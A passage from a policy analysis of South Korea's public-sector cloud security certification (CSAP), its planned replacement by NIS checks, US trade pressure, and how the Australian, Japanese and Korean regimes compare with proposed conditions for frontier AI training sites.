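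The equipment rule works similarly. The American groups agreed that the Korean test was redundant but disagreed on what should replace it. CCIA wanted the ministry to accept products tested under Common Criteria, an international standard that South Korea recognizes. The Chamber preferred FedRAMP, the American government's cloud certification, because it thought Common Criteria suited hardware better than cloud software.

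None of these rules mentions foreign ownership. An American company could in principle have passed by building a separate, locally staffed cloud with Korean encryption. A Korean company that ran its service from Singapore would have failed. But Korean companies selling mainly at home already met most of the conditions, while American companies would have had to redesign their services for a single customer group.

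### Three tiers on paper

On 29 December 2022 the ministry proposed dividing the single certificate into three tiers, according to Oh's *Administrative Notice for Cloud Security Certification 3-Tier System*. Each public body would assign each of its systems to a tier and then buy a service certified for that tier.

| Tier | Systems it covers | Separation from private customers | Criteria compared with the old certificate |
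|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public data with no personal information | Logical | Relaxed |
| Medium | Non-public business data | Physical | About the same |
| High | Sensitive information and internal administration | Physical | Stricter |

The ministry allowed some flexibility at the top, because a public body could place a less important internal system in the medium tier.

Suppose a city wants to move three systems to the cloud. Its website, which lists bus times and beach openings, belongs in the low tier, so it could run on a cloud that also serves private companies. Its campsite booking system holds names and telephone numbers, so it needs at least the medium tier and separate hardware. Its system for approving internal documents would normally go in the high tier, unless the city judged it unimportant enough for the medium tier.

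Trade groups disagree about how far the low tier relaxed the location rules. CCIA wrote in 2024 that it allowed flexibility on the location of computing resources. BSA and the Chamber both said that data and staff still had to be in South Korea. The ministry announced that assessors would get new items to check that low-tier systems and data stayed in the country. This supports BSA and the Chamber on data, and suggests that CCIA was probably mistaken.

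### Which tiers came into force

The low tier took effect when the ministry adopted the revised notice on 31 January 2023. The ministry had promised the medium and high tiers within the year, after trials, but did not publish draft criteria for them until 6 February 2024. The draft added four items for the high tier, including blocking outside networks and automating security patches, and clarified the medium tier's rules on separation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Revision of Public Notice on Cloud Computing Service Security Certification*. Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as under deliberation in December 2025.

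Sources disagree about whether all three tiers took effect. The February 2026 article by ZDNet Korea says that the ministry launched only the low tier and kept the standard and simple certificates for software. Press and law-firm accounts often describe all three tiers as operating. A September 2024 newsletter from the Korean law firm Hwawoo does so (Hwawoo's *클라우드 컴퓨팅 서비스 보안 인증제도(CSAP)*), and in April 2026 KT Cloud said that two of its AI products had won "mid-tier" certification, according to Digital Today's *KT Cloud wins CSAP certification for AI Foundry public products*.

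The second version fits the regulatory record better. The old full certificate seems to have stayed in use for everything above the low tier. Since the ministry had planned to keep the medium criteria at the existing level, companies may call the old certificate "medium". This would explain KT Cloud's announcement, although it doesn't prove the company used the word that way. The label made little difference to foreign providers, because they still needed separate hardware to host anything above the low tier.

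### The dispute over the tiers

The government started the argument over CSAP in June 2022 by announcing that it would relax the certification, according to Yozm IT's *클라우드 ‘파워 게임’ 중심에 놓인 CSAP 주요 이슈*. Foreign companies were hopeful at first. That November, Jang Hwajin, the head of Google Cloud Korea, said his company would seek certification if the rules changed (Lee, in *Google Cloud "Innovation in Public Market with CSAP Mitigation"*).

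Korean cloud companies feared losing the one market they controlled. AWS had nearly 70% of the country's cloud market and Microsoft about 10%, according to Fair Trade Commission figures quoted by Park. An official at one Korean company said American firms could afford to undercut local prices. Yoon Young-chan, a lawmaker from the then-opposition Democratic Party, warned that the change would threaten the domestic industry's survival.

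The public sector was worth more to these companies than its size suggests. They faced less competition there and could use the contracts they won to show private customers their experience, according to Asia Economy's *MS Unlocks Public Cloud Gate...Industry Fears "Even Native Territory Taken Away"*.

On 12 January 2023, Naver Cloud executive Park Won-gi said European and Asian governments were becoming interested in "sovereign" clouds under local control, and he wondered why South Korea was going the other way (Lee, *Park Won-gi, CEO of Naver Cloud, "CSAP Reorganization Differs from Global Trends"*). He also reported a view within the industry that if the government opened any of the three tiers, it should open all of them at once. This would probably have suited Korean companies, because the ministry expected the upper tiers to create new business for them, while opening only the low tier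 mainly brought them new competitors.

The comparison with other countries was weaker than Korean companies suggested, since Australia and Japan both let AWS host government systems.

Other Korean companies stood to gain from the change. The ministry said logical separation would let more Korean software companies sell to public bodies. Many of them had built their products on AWS and would otherwise have had to move to another cloud. Companies that resell and manage foreign clouds, such as Megazone Cloud and Bespin Global, could also expect more work.

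American industry groups thought the reform didn't go nearly far enough. The Chamber called CSAP a technical barrier to trade because an American provider would need a separate product architecture just for South Korea. It wanted the medium tier to allow logical separation too, with physical separation required only for the most sensitive systems, such as those for national security. It also objected that the ministry had adopted the notice one day after the comment period closed, which left little time to read the comments.

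In 2024, CCIA also argued that CSAP conflicted with South Korea's trade commitments. South Korea had agreed, under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and its free-trade agreement with the United States, to open government computer services to American suppliers. The procurement agreement also bars technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Whether CSAP broke these commitments depends largely on whether its requirements were necessary for security, which the two sides disputed.

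The American groups had some good evidence on that question. More than 75% of FedRAMP authorizations were for medium-level services, according to CCIA, and about 40% of those ran on public or hybrid clouds without full physical separation. CCIA also argued that backups abroad would be safer, given the threats South Korea faces. But the United States was certifying mostly American companies, whose staff and headquarters were under its jurisdiction. A Korean official could reasonably accept logical separation from a Korean provider but hesitate to accept it from a company whose engineers work under another country's laws.

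### Who passed

By February 2026, KISA had issued 262 certificates since the scheme began: 237 for software, 20 for infrastructure and five for remote desktops. ZDNet Korea puts the number still valid at 193, but its breakdown by type adds up to 206, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Both numbers are well above the 114 valid certificates that Hwawoo reported in September 2024. Most of the growth came from software, with 54 new certificates in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Didim365 Achieves Top Rank in CSAP Consulting*.

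The three largest American providers all received low-tier certificates within about four months:

| Provider | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Announced 2 December 2024 | Azure's Korea region, including computing, storage, databases and Azure OpenAI |
| Google | Between December 2024 and 1 April 2025 | Not widely reported |
| AWS | 28 March 2025 | 191 services in the Seoul region |

These certificates suggest that the low-tier rules were costly but possible for foreign companies to meet, which weakens the strongest American claim. BSA and CCIA had argued in February 2024, when no foreign company was known to have passed, that the remaining rules kept foreign companies out even at the low tier. *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions*, by the American think tank ITIF, still said in May 2025 that US providers could not serve even low-tier customers, although all three had their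 certificates by then.

It is less clear how the companies met these requirements. Microsoft and AWS announced their certificates without explaining how they handled Korean encryption or locally based staff. They may have set up special arrangements for public-sector customers, or KISA may have applied the staff rule to only some of the people who run the service. The answer would show how much control South Korea actually gained over the control plane.

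### What the low tier is worth

A low-tier certificate lets a provider host government websites or tourist information, but not a reservation system that stores personal data, according to Jungwon Yoon of *Asia Economy*. When AWS presented its Korean projects in April 2025, the reported examples were a women's university, a commercial high school and a university hospital group.

Opinions differ on how much of the public market this opens. BSA said the low tier covered only a small share of public bodies' systems because so many contain personal information. A Korean industry source told Asia Economy in December 2024 that most services able to move to the cloud were in the low tier, so the market was almost fully open. Both had a reason to exaggerate, since BSA wanted the rules relaxed further and Korean companies wanted them kept. The American side kept pressing for access to the medium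 tier, which the US Trade Representative took up in 2025. This suggests that the low tier alone was not worth very much to the American side.

Yoon Jungwon, who heads AWS's public-sector business in South Korea, said physical separation was now the main difference between the low and medium tiers. He argued that logical separation was also safe and that the US Department of Defense allowed it to a significant extent.

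CSAP has also covered AI services for some time. Microsoft's certificate includes Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and KT Cloud's certified products help public bodies connect AI models to their own documents. KISA assessed both companies' services as it would any other cloud service. None of the 14 control areas deals specifically with AI models or their weights.

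## Why is South Korea replacing the certification, and what will follow it?

On 20 April 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT and the NIS announced that a single NIS check would replace CSAP for public-sector cloud services from July 2027. Kim Chang-seop, a deputy director of the NIS, said the change would free companies from double regulation and improve the security of public clouds, according to ZDNet Korea.

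The government also had its own reason to make private clouds easier to use. In September 2025 a battery caught fire at the state data center in Daejeon, and all 709 government systems housed there stopped. Full recovery took 95 days, according to a February 2026 paper by the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body. The committee wants to expand the use of private clouds across about 15,000 public systems by 2030.

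### What the April decision changes

The reform splits up CSAP's four annexes of criteria. The first three, which cover management, physical security and technical security, become a voluntary addition to the Information Security Management System (ISMS), the ministry's general security certification for companies. The fourth, which contains the public-sector rules that kept foreign providers out, goes to the NIS.

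Some companies, including data-center operators, must already hold an ISMS certificate. The reform does not require them to meet the criteria transferred from CSAP, so a data-center operator that rents space only to private companies takes on no new duties.

The government will honor existing CSAP certificates until they expire. A company that gets one in June 2027 can avoid the NIS check for five years, so the old and new rules could both apply until mid-2032. AWS, for example, could keep serving low-tier systems on its present certificate until March 2030. It would presumably need to pass the new check to host anything more sensitive.

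A public-private review committee will assess whether the NIS's findings are fair and sound. Its members will include people recommended by the ministry and experts from industry and universities. The NIS also plans to use the three bodies that now assess services for CSAP and to waive items a company has already passed under similar certificates.

### Three grades of data

The new check follows N2SF, the NIS's National Network Security Framework, which was due to take effect in May 2026. CSAP's tiers rank whole systems by importance, whereas N2SF sorts the data inside them into classified (C), sensitive (S) and open (O) grades. The NIS described how it would apply the grades to cloud services at a conference in Seoul on 17 September, as ZDNet Korea reported:

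| Grade | What it covers | Old tier | Where agencies may keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Legal secrets, defense and diplomacy, ongoing trials, anything whose release would endanger lives or property | High | A public-private cloud inside a facility that the state controls |
| Sensitive | Personal data, audits, companies' business information, logs and temporary backups | Medium | The above, or a private cloud that keeps public data on its own hardware |
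| Open | Everything else, including non-public data after special treatment | Low | Any of the above, or a private cloud with logical separation |

The only public-private center of the kind that classified data requires is at the government's Daegu site.

The old tiers match the new grades less closely than they appear to in the table. In the earlier example, the city's website data is open and its campsite bookings are sensitive, much as before. Its system for approving internal documents would normally have gone in the high tier, but most of the documents might be only sensitive. The city could then move the system to a private cloud, unless a few classified files kept all of it in a state facility.

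*공공 클라우드 전환, 보안·개방 해법 찾아야* (최, 2026) reports that mixed systems of this kind are common. Agencies may have to split them up or add access controls, and state data centers have limited room for whatever must stay. Agencies have also graded similar data differently. *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* (박, 2026) reported that the NIS was therefore drafting a classification guide, based partly on American standards and due by the end of 2026.

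Public systems will also be ranked in a second way, separate from the grades. After the fire, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety announced that it would sort about 16,000 of them into four classes by how much their failure would affect citizens. The two rankings could differ for the same system, since a bus timetable could be open data and still belong to a system that must recover quickly. ZDNet Korea warned in April that agencies might delay cloud purchases until they knew which ranking to follow. Because equipment usually lasts at least five years, an agency that bought its own servers in the meantime might not reconsider the cloud until the 2030s.

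### The draft guideline

The NIS will apply the new rules through its National Cloud Computing Security Guidelines, and it circulated a draft revision in August 2026. Nearly all the changes concern sensitive data:

| Subject | Present rule for the medium tier | Draft rule for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate hardware for the whole service | Separate hardware for the data plane, logical separation for the control plane |
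| Location | All systems and operations staff in South Korea | Data plane in South Korea, while the control plane and its staff may be abroad |
| Encryption | Modules that the NIS has validated | Also products certified to international standards such as AES |
| Equipment | Products that have passed Korean security tests | Also products with international certificates, such as Common Criteria |

An American provider hosting the campsite bookings would have to keep the names and telephone numbers on servers in South Korea that no private customer uses. Its engineers could still manage those servers from Oregon.

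The one condition on running the control plane abroad is that the provider must guarantee "cyber security activities", which probably means that the NIS must still be able to monitor the service and investigate attacks. Press accounts don't explain what the provider would have to do, and the value of the condition depends on that.

ZDNet Korea also reported that the rules for classified and open data would stay the same. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce understood the low tier, which covers open data, to require staff in South Korea. If both are right, a provider could manage sensitive data from abroad but not open data such as a city's bus timetable. That would be odd, so either the summary was imprecise or KISA has applied the low-tier rule more flexibly than the Chamber feared.

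The draft exempts some services from the check. An agency could subscribe to a commercial generative AI service, Korean or foreign, without a cloud check if it used the service only for public information. If a ministry used ChatGPT to summarize published statistics, for example, the NIS would have no reason to examine the data center where the model runs. Other exemptions cover cloud services tied to special equipment, such as patrol robots, and research systems with no link to an institution's network.

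### Still a draft in late 2026

The guideline has missed at least two expected dates. In April the government said it would revise the guideline in the first half of 2026. On 2 September the NIS was expected to publish it as early as that month, according to *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다* (최, 2026). Two weeks later, the NIS official who presented it in Seoul still called it a draft and said consultation was continuing. No final version appears to have been publicly reported by early December, so the terms above could still change.

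Recent cyberattacks may have made officials more cautious. In November the NIS asked 2,100 public institutions to run emergency security checks after attacks on financial companies exposed about 100,000 items of personal information (The Korea Times, *NIS asks 2,100 public institutions to conduct emergency cybersecurity checks*, 2026). In his November column, 최 wrote that such attacks made the government warier of letting outside companies run its systems, though it needed their technology for AI.

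### American trade pressure

The United States had been objecting to CSAP through trade channels for some time. Its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers listed public-sector cloud certification among American industry's complaints about South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily. In February 2026, the software industry group BSA told the US Trade Representative that South Korea was reportedly planning changes to CSAP that could worsen access.

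The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) sent its next annual report to President Trump and Congress on 31 March (USTR, 2026). Its summary of South Korean barriers was three pages longer than the year before and had a new section on AI infrastructure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. In that section, USTR criticized the Ministry of Science and ICT for letting only Korean companies bid in a May 2025 tender for advanced GPUs and cloud services. The United States thus treated a host country's choice of AI chip suppliers as a trade barrier, and would probably object in the same way to ownership conditions on an American AI site.

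South Korea's trade ministry replied the next day that it would keep consulting Washington about the issues in the report (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*). An editorial in the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) defended CSAP and physical separation as minimum safeguards for public data and warned against letting Washington dismiss them as "technology protectionism".

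The government announced the switch to a single NIS check less than three weeks after the American report, without promising foreign companies better access. The newspaper 경향신문 reported the same day that foreign companies' prospects would probably depend on trade talks between the two countries, and that Washington had asked South Korea to change its rules on physical separation and data location.

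By September 최 was reporting that the government had decided to open the market because its cloud rules had become a trade dispute with the United States and because AI was increasing demand for cloud services. He did not attribute this explanation to a named official. At the Seoul conference, the NIS presented the changes as an update to reflect cloud technology and international standards.

The draft's contents support 최's account. American groups had complained about requirements for physical separation, staff location, Korean ciphers and Korean equipment tests, and the draft relaxes all four for sensitive data. The same changes would also help a government that wanted more cloud capacity quickly, so they don't prove the account. But a purely technical review would have been less likely to match the American complaints so closely.

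South Korea still requires sensitive data to stay in the country on separate hardware, although the Chamber had asked for logical separation at this level. The cloud rules are part of a wider dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* lists proposed network fees, rules for online platforms and limits on exporting location data among the other American complaints. Conceding on the cloud rules could help Seoul in any of those arguments.

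A host country that wants to set terms for American AI companies should therefore expect to negotiate with the US government as well as the companies. South Korea had strong leverage, because foreign providers needed its approval to sell to most of its public sector, but it still moved toward the American position. A country competing for AI data centers would probably find it harder to resist.

### The dispute over control planes abroad

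Korean providers complain that the government required them to build separate public-sector clouds, with staff and control planes in South Korea, while American companies could avoid much of that cost by running Korean services from control planes they already have abroad. The Korean providers say they don't object to foreign competition in itself. One Korean executive told ZDNet Korea that foreign companies should adapt to the rules, rather than the government changing the rules for them.

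The draft does not appear to reserve this option for foreign companies. A Korean provider could also move its control plane abroad, though it would have little reason to. It might gain more from the switch to logical separation, which could let it run one control plane in Seoul for both public and private customers. But it would have to redesign its systems and have them checked again, and it still would not recover the money it spent on the old arrangement.

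At a meeting on 26 August, the main Korean providers asked the government to recognize their existing certificates and infrastructure and check only what the new rules change, according to ZDNet Korea. They also asked for more time to prepare and for advice on security requirements before they build new services. The five-year validity of old certificates meets part of this request, but it doesn't help a company whose investment loses value because a competitor no longer has to match it. Foreign companies seem to be getting ready. ZDNet Korea reported that the number of foreign infrastructure services registered on the government's purchasing system was already growing quickly in June.

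The providers' security argument is stronger. A ministry might keep its files on servers in Seoul that are managed by a control plane in Oregon. If a faulty update to the control plane locked every clerk out, the files would be intact, but the logs explaining the failure would be in Oregon. Korean officials could inspect the servers, but they would need the provider's cooperation or help from the American authorities to get the logs. One executive doubted that officials could investigate a foreign company as thoroughly as they now investigate Korean ones.

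The control plane also holds information that could help an attacker, such as an agency's accounts and the layout of its systems, even if no citizen's records leave the country. The Korean companies accept that logical separation can be secure, but they doubt that the government would keep enough control once the system and its staff are under another country's jurisdiction.

A contract could reduce the problem by requiring the provider to keep copies of its logs in South Korea and give investigators access to them. The government could also require a local emergency team authorized to run the service if the link abroad failed. Neither measure would give South Korea full control, because the provider's headquarters would still write the software and decide who has the highest permissions.

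The same problem arises at a frontier AI site, where the developer could move models and start training runs from another country. If the host country regulates only the location of the chips, it leaves most everyday decisions to whoever runs the control plane.

### Will the NIS explain its decisions?

Cloud companies welcomed the end of the double check but worried about leaving the decision to an intelligence agency. A former official who worked on the government's digital platform committee in 2022 warned in ZDNet Korea that the process could become a "black box". He wrote that even companies with CSAP certificates had not known exactly what the NIS review required and had often learned of new demands only during the review. This may explain why companies described the review as a real obstacle, although certification was supposed to make approval almost automatic.

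The NIS replied that it would manage the criteria and procedures, while the review committee would judge individual results independently. It also promised to publish operating rules and a commentary in the first half of 2027. Publishing them would be an improvement, but companies might see the details only weeks before the new check begins.

The former official wanted South Korea to change the method of assessment as well as the assessor. He pointed to FedRAMP 20x, the American government's new approach, in which a provider's systems automatically report measurable security data. According to him, the average approval time in the United States fell from more than 12 months to about five weeks. Some of the security data could come from a control plane abroad, so the method might also make foreign providers easier to supervise.

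Transparency also matters politically. If the published rules become easier for foreign companies but the NIS keeps wide discretion, the agency could still reject them in individual cases. Korean officials might value that flexibility, but American companies would probably see it as the old barrier in a less visible form, and the trade dispute could continue after the new guideline takes effect.

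### How should providers separate GPU clusters?

The draft's rule for sensitive data is fairly clear for ordinary servers and storage, but Korean providers say it is not clear enough for AI. GPUs process data, so they could count as part of the data plane. Providers want to know how far they must separate the GPUs that public bodies use from those that private customers use, and where outside software connections and online marketplaces belong.

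Whether the rule requires separate hardware or allows logical separation could make a large difference to the price. AI servers often contain eight GPUs. If an agency needs two of them for sensitive data and the rule requires separate hardware, the provider may have to leave the other six idle or find another public customer for them. Logical separation would let the provider rent them to private companies, but it would then have to show that no data could pass between customers through the server's memory, its network or the storage they share.

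A strict rule could also affect where foreign AI models run. If a welfare office wanted an American model to read benefit applications, the GPUs that processed them would have to be in South Korea and serve only public bodies. The same machines would hold a copy of the model's weights, under security rules designed to protect the applications. The published accounts of the draft don't mention a requirement to protect the weights.

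## Would any of the three regimes catch a frontier training site today?

In late 2026, none of the three regimes would cover a training site that had no public bodies or essential-service companies as customers. If the site takes on such a customer, one of the regimes can apply, but mostly to the equipment that customer uses. The gap is easiest to measure by comparing the regimes with the conditions that people have proposed for frontier training sites.

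### What researchers and governments want to require

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should regulate AI developers partly through the companies that supply their computing power. It compares these companies to airlines, which must keep security plans, check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. Its main example was an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed several similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties apply to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they train their models.

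The most basic condition is to protect model weights from theft. Heim and colleagues would also protect the training data, the model's design and its algorithms. They considered both the cloud company and the developer responsible for security, because a well-guarded data center is of limited use if the developer is careless. The EU's Act requires developers to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on.

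Governments have also sought reports of large training runs. The American order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (the calculations a chip performs). In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could help check such reports, because their billing records and basic technical data show how much computing a customer uses, and probably whether it is training a model or running one. They acknowledged that a customer might try to disguise its work.

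Identity checks on compute customers are modeled on the rules that make banks verify who their clients are. The American order would have had cloud companies check their foreign customers. For a host such as Japan, an American laboratory is the foreign customer, and its identity is already known. The check would matter more if the laboratory sublet some of its chips. Heim and colleagues also wanted the rules to cover companies that use their own computers, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its training "internal".

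Incident-reporting rules would require the developer or the cloud company to tell the government about thefts, break-ins and dangerous behavior by a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. Heim and colleagues emphasize record-keeping more, because it would let investigators work out afterwards who had used the computers and for what.

Access for evaluators means letting outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities, preferably before its release. A landlord or cloud company can't arrange this without the developer. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can't tell whether a customer has run a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. They hoped that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the owner of the machine, would eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

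The strongest proposal is a power to suspend work. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer without a required license, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but that doesn't stop a training run.

Heim and colleagues offered their ideas for debate and did not work out the law outside the United States. They warned that developers might move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments acted together.

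### A 300 MW site with no government customer

Suppose an investment fund owns a 300 MW data center. An American cloud company leases the building and fills it with AI chips, and an American laboratory uses them to train its next model. No public body, bank or other essential-service company uses the site.

At the ratio Naver expects for its Sejong site, the building would hold about 150,000 chips. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the cluster achieves 40% of that in practice, the total is 6 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run using all of them would pass the EU's threshold in about two days and the old American one in about 19 days, or sooner with newer chips. Any reporting rule based on these thresholds would apply to the site.

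In Australia, the HCF would not bind any of the three companies, because none of them hosts government data there and nothing would trigger an assessment. The site would fall under the Department of Home Affairs' third level, "Uncertified", which requires no application, and the department could not demand anything from it. If the companies refused to cooperate, they would lose only the chance of government work.

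The cloud company might already hold a Strategic certificate for its other Australian data centers, but that certificate would not cover the new building. The company's deed might still give the government some influence over its ownership or management, but nothing published suggests that Home Affairs could use the deed to regulate a building that holds no government data.

In Japan, only designated operators must file, and none of the three companies is one. The cloud company could put 150,000 chips into service without triggering a review, because the chips would not support any of the 15 listed services. Officials therefore could not impose a waiting period, recommend changes or issue an order. A subsidy might give the government some influence, but METI tells applicants that it pays only for orders and contracts made after it approves their plan, so a grant would come too late to set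 terms for chips the company had already ordered.

South Korea's CSAP would not apply either, since the cloud company isn't selling to a public body. If the company never sought certification, KISA would have no reason to inspect the building and no certificate to revoke. The planned NIS check also starts when a public body wants to use a cloud service.

These results follow from the published rules with little interpretation. The harder questions arise when the site takes on a customer covered by one of the regimes.

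### A federal agency's data in the next hall

If the fund took back one hall and rented it to an Australian federal agency for PROTECTED files, it would have to apply for certification, because the agency needs a certified provider. It would probably submit only an enclave for certification, so that the laboratory's staff wouldn't need clearances or escorts.

Some requirements would still affect the rest of the building. The fund must show that its water, fuel, gas and air conditioning, all of which the two halls might share, can withstand a disaster. Assessors could reasonably ask what would happen to the agency's cooling if the training cluster had a fault. They would also examine the fund's owners and the companies that own its monitoring systems. The fund must show that nobody on Australia's sanctions list has access, so it would probably have to check the laboratory and the cloud company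 against that list.

The guide's data-protection requirement probably covers the agency's files but not the laboratory's model weights, because the framework exists to protect government data. A broader reading could include the weights, since they are also data. The fund would not have to report the training run or let anyone test the model.

The agency's presence could still affect the laboratory later. If the laboratory wanted to expand into more halls and draw more power from the shared supply, the fund might have to report this to Home Affairs as a Relevant Change. Home Affairs would then consider the effect on the agency, and the fund could have to choose between its two tenants. At a 300 MW site, the laboratory would probably pay far more rent than the agency, so the fund might ask the agency to leave.

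A new building would also have trouble getting certified while registrations are paused. If the fund had registered before the pause, the agency could apply for an exemption while certification was pending. Otherwise the agency would have to find another building for its PROTECTED files.

A Japanese ministry in the next hall would not trigger screening under the ESPA, because central government is not one of the 15 sectors. If the tenant were a South Korean public body, KISA's assessors would inspect the part of the data center that served it, but probably not the laboratory's separate cluster.

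### A bank's core system on the same cloud

Now suppose a designated Japanese bank runs its core system on the same company's cloud in the hall next door. The bank has to file a plan. The Financial Services Agency's June 2024 guide for financial companies, *金融分野における経済安全保障推進法の特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の解説*, lists a bank's systems for deposits, loans and transfers as specified critical facilities. Their components include the applications, operating systems, servers and storage. Virtualization software counts as an operating system, so the cloud company would almost certainly appear in the plan.

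According to the agency, equipment is a component only if its failure or misuse would directly impair the critical system. The laboratory's chips would not count as a component merely because they were in the same building. If a training run crashed, the bank could still process transfers.

The control plane, the software that creates and manages the bank's virtual machines, is a less certain case. The agency also treats some supporting systems as critical facilities, including any that let a critical system share hardware with other systems, and any used to operate a critical facility, unless they can only monitor it. The control plane seems to fit one or both descriptions, and the cloud company may also use it to manage the laboratory's cluster. Officials could then ask who has administrator rights and recommend limits on them, which might incidentally make the laboratory's weights a little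 safer. This is an inference from the guide's general wording, since the guide does not discuss AI clusters.

Training is probably exempt even if the bank does it. The agency excludes development environments, the systems on which companies write and test programs, because customers don't depend on them. If the bank rented part of the cluster to train a model that approves transfers, it might have to file once the model went into service.

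Officials could also learn late that the bank was using the site. If the bank kept only a backup of its core system there, the backup would enter service when a disaster forced the bank to use it. The agency recommends filing when the bank installs the backup, but also accepts an emergency notice after the disaster.

If officials objected to the cloud company, they could order the bank to change its plan. The bank might have to switch providers, but the laboratory could continue training. An Australian or South Korean bank using the same cloud would not bring the site under the HCF or CSAP, because both schemes are for public-sector customers.

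### A ministry buys access to the finished model

In the last variant, the laboratory finishes training and a ministry buys access to the model. The model would then run at an inference site, which may be in a different building or country. A cloud running the model on an Australian department's PROTECTED files would need an HCF certificate, but the training site would not, because it never held the files.

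In South Korea, the NIS's draft rules on location and separate hardware could apply to the GPUs that run the model on a ministry's sensitive data, but would not require anyone to inspect the site where the laboratory trained it.

The training site would be covered more directly if the laboratory adapted the model on the ministry's own files, because the site would then store and process government data. Under the HCF, the cloud company would probably need certification for the machines that did this work, and in South Korea CSAP's rules on location and separation could apply. The laboratory could avoid these requirements for its large training cluster by adapting the model on a small certified one.

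A Japanese ministry is not a designated operator, so its purchase of the model would not trigger the ESPA. But if a designated bank bought the model for its core system, the screening would come closer to the training site than in any of the other cases. The Cabinet Office's checklist includes whether suppliers use physical and digital controls to keep unauthorized people out of their "manufacturing environment", which includes the development environment. It also includes checks for unauthorized changes during development. If the model counted as critical equipment or a component, the laboratory's training cluster would arguably be part of that environment.

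The bank could then ask the laboratory for evidence, such as its rules on who may enter the building or open the model's files. These clauses are meant to prevent tampering. Theft of the weights would not in itself violate them, but access controls that stop someone from altering a model also make it harder to copy. But the bank would not necessarily have to take these particular measures.

This inquiry would apply wherever the laboratory had trained the model. A Japanese bank could ask the same questions about a cluster in Ohio. If the cluster were in Japan but the bank that bought the model was in Singapore, the Japanese screening would not apply. The power therefore depends on the location of the customer rather than that of the data center.

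### How close the existing clauses come

The table below compares the six proposed conditions with the nearest clause in each regime. "Close" means the clause would partly satisfy the condition if it applied to the site. "Distant" means the clause has a similar form but a different purpose. The clauses come from published rules and guides, but the ratings are judgments, since no government appears to have applied these rules to a training site.

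| Proposed condition | Australia: HCF | Japan: ESPA screening | South Korea: CSAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Close: protect data in storage, processing and transit | Close: suppliers control access to their development environment | Close: encryption and access control for the certified service |
| Reporting of large training runs | None | None | None |
| Identity checks on compute customers | Close: keep sanctioned people and companies out of the facility | None: operators identify their suppliers, not the suppliers' other customers | None in the published control areas |
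| Incident reporting | Distant: report changes that may harm the Commonwealth | Distant: the checklist includes a plan for handling incidents | Close: incident response is one of the control areas |
| Access for evaluators | Distant: officials inspect the site | Distant: officials can inspect operators, and suppliers agree to cooperate if someone suspects tampering | Distant: assessors inspect the site and return every year |
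| Power to suspend work | Distant: loss of the certificate | Close: a minister can order an operator to change or abandon an installation | Distant: revocation of the certificate |

None of the regimes requires companies to report training runs or anything equivalent. They cover who supplies a system, where it is and how the provider protects it, but not how much computing it does. A Japanese introduction plan, for example, gives the date when a bank's new servers go into service, but would not show whether the bank used them for ten minutes a day or ran them at full power for three months. Officials would need a new kind of information from the cloud company, which probably already collects it for billing.

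Japan handles incident reporting mainly through a separate law on attacks against important computers, Act No. 42 of 2025. In 2026, the Cabinet Office and seven ministries drafted an order on how infrastructure operators should report such attacks. The law also requires operators to register the computers concerned and sets penalties, according to KDDI Research's *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (2026). The Cabinet Secretariat noted in July 2026 that the law also covers companies subject to ESPA screening. Because both laws rely on designating operators, the site in the original example would have no duty to report under this part of the cyber law either.

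The inspection clauses are of limited use for testing models. KISA's assessors could check the locks and access records, and Australian officials could walk through the certified hall, but neither would learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They would need access to the model, time on the laboratory's chips and skilled testers to find that out. None of the three regimes requires a developer to provide the access or the computing time.

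Of the three, Japan has the strongest power to stop something, because disobeying a minister's order is a crime. But the order would bind the bank, which would have to change or abandon its own installation. Under the proposal by Heim and colleagues, the cloud company would cut off the developer. To stop a training run this way, the government would need authority over the cloud company or the developer, which the ESPA does not give it.

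## What would have to change to extend each regime to frontier AI compute?

Australia's Department of Home Affairs and South Korea's NIS could rewrite their own rules within months, but those rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the state. Japan's screening is compulsory, so it could do more, but only the Diet could extend it to a training site that has no essential-service customers.

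### Australia: new criteria or a new purchasing rule

The HCF is policy, so Home Affairs can change it without asking Parliament. The smallest change would be to add AI criteria for certified services to the version it is already drafting. These criteria could require a provider that runs AI models for agencies to limit who can copy the weights, log everyone who opens them and report attempted thefts.

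These criteria would protect the copy of the model that serves the government. But Home Affairs certifies each site, or even an enclave within it, separately, so a provider could guard the weights carefully in the data hall that serves the government and take fewer precautions in a neighboring one.

The criteria would have to apply to the whole company to cover a frontier site. Home Affairs could offer a Strategic certificate only to companies that meet a security standard at every large AI site they run in Australia, whoever the customer is. This would cover NEXTDC, which is to build OpenAI's site in Sydney. NEXTDC said in December 2025 that the framework covered all its large data centers except one, so it would have a lot to lose by refusing. As landlord, it could guard the building and report changes of tenant, but it would need a lease clause to influence how OpenAI protects its model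 weights. The condition would not cover Western Downs, because its developer, Zerra DC, holds no certificate.

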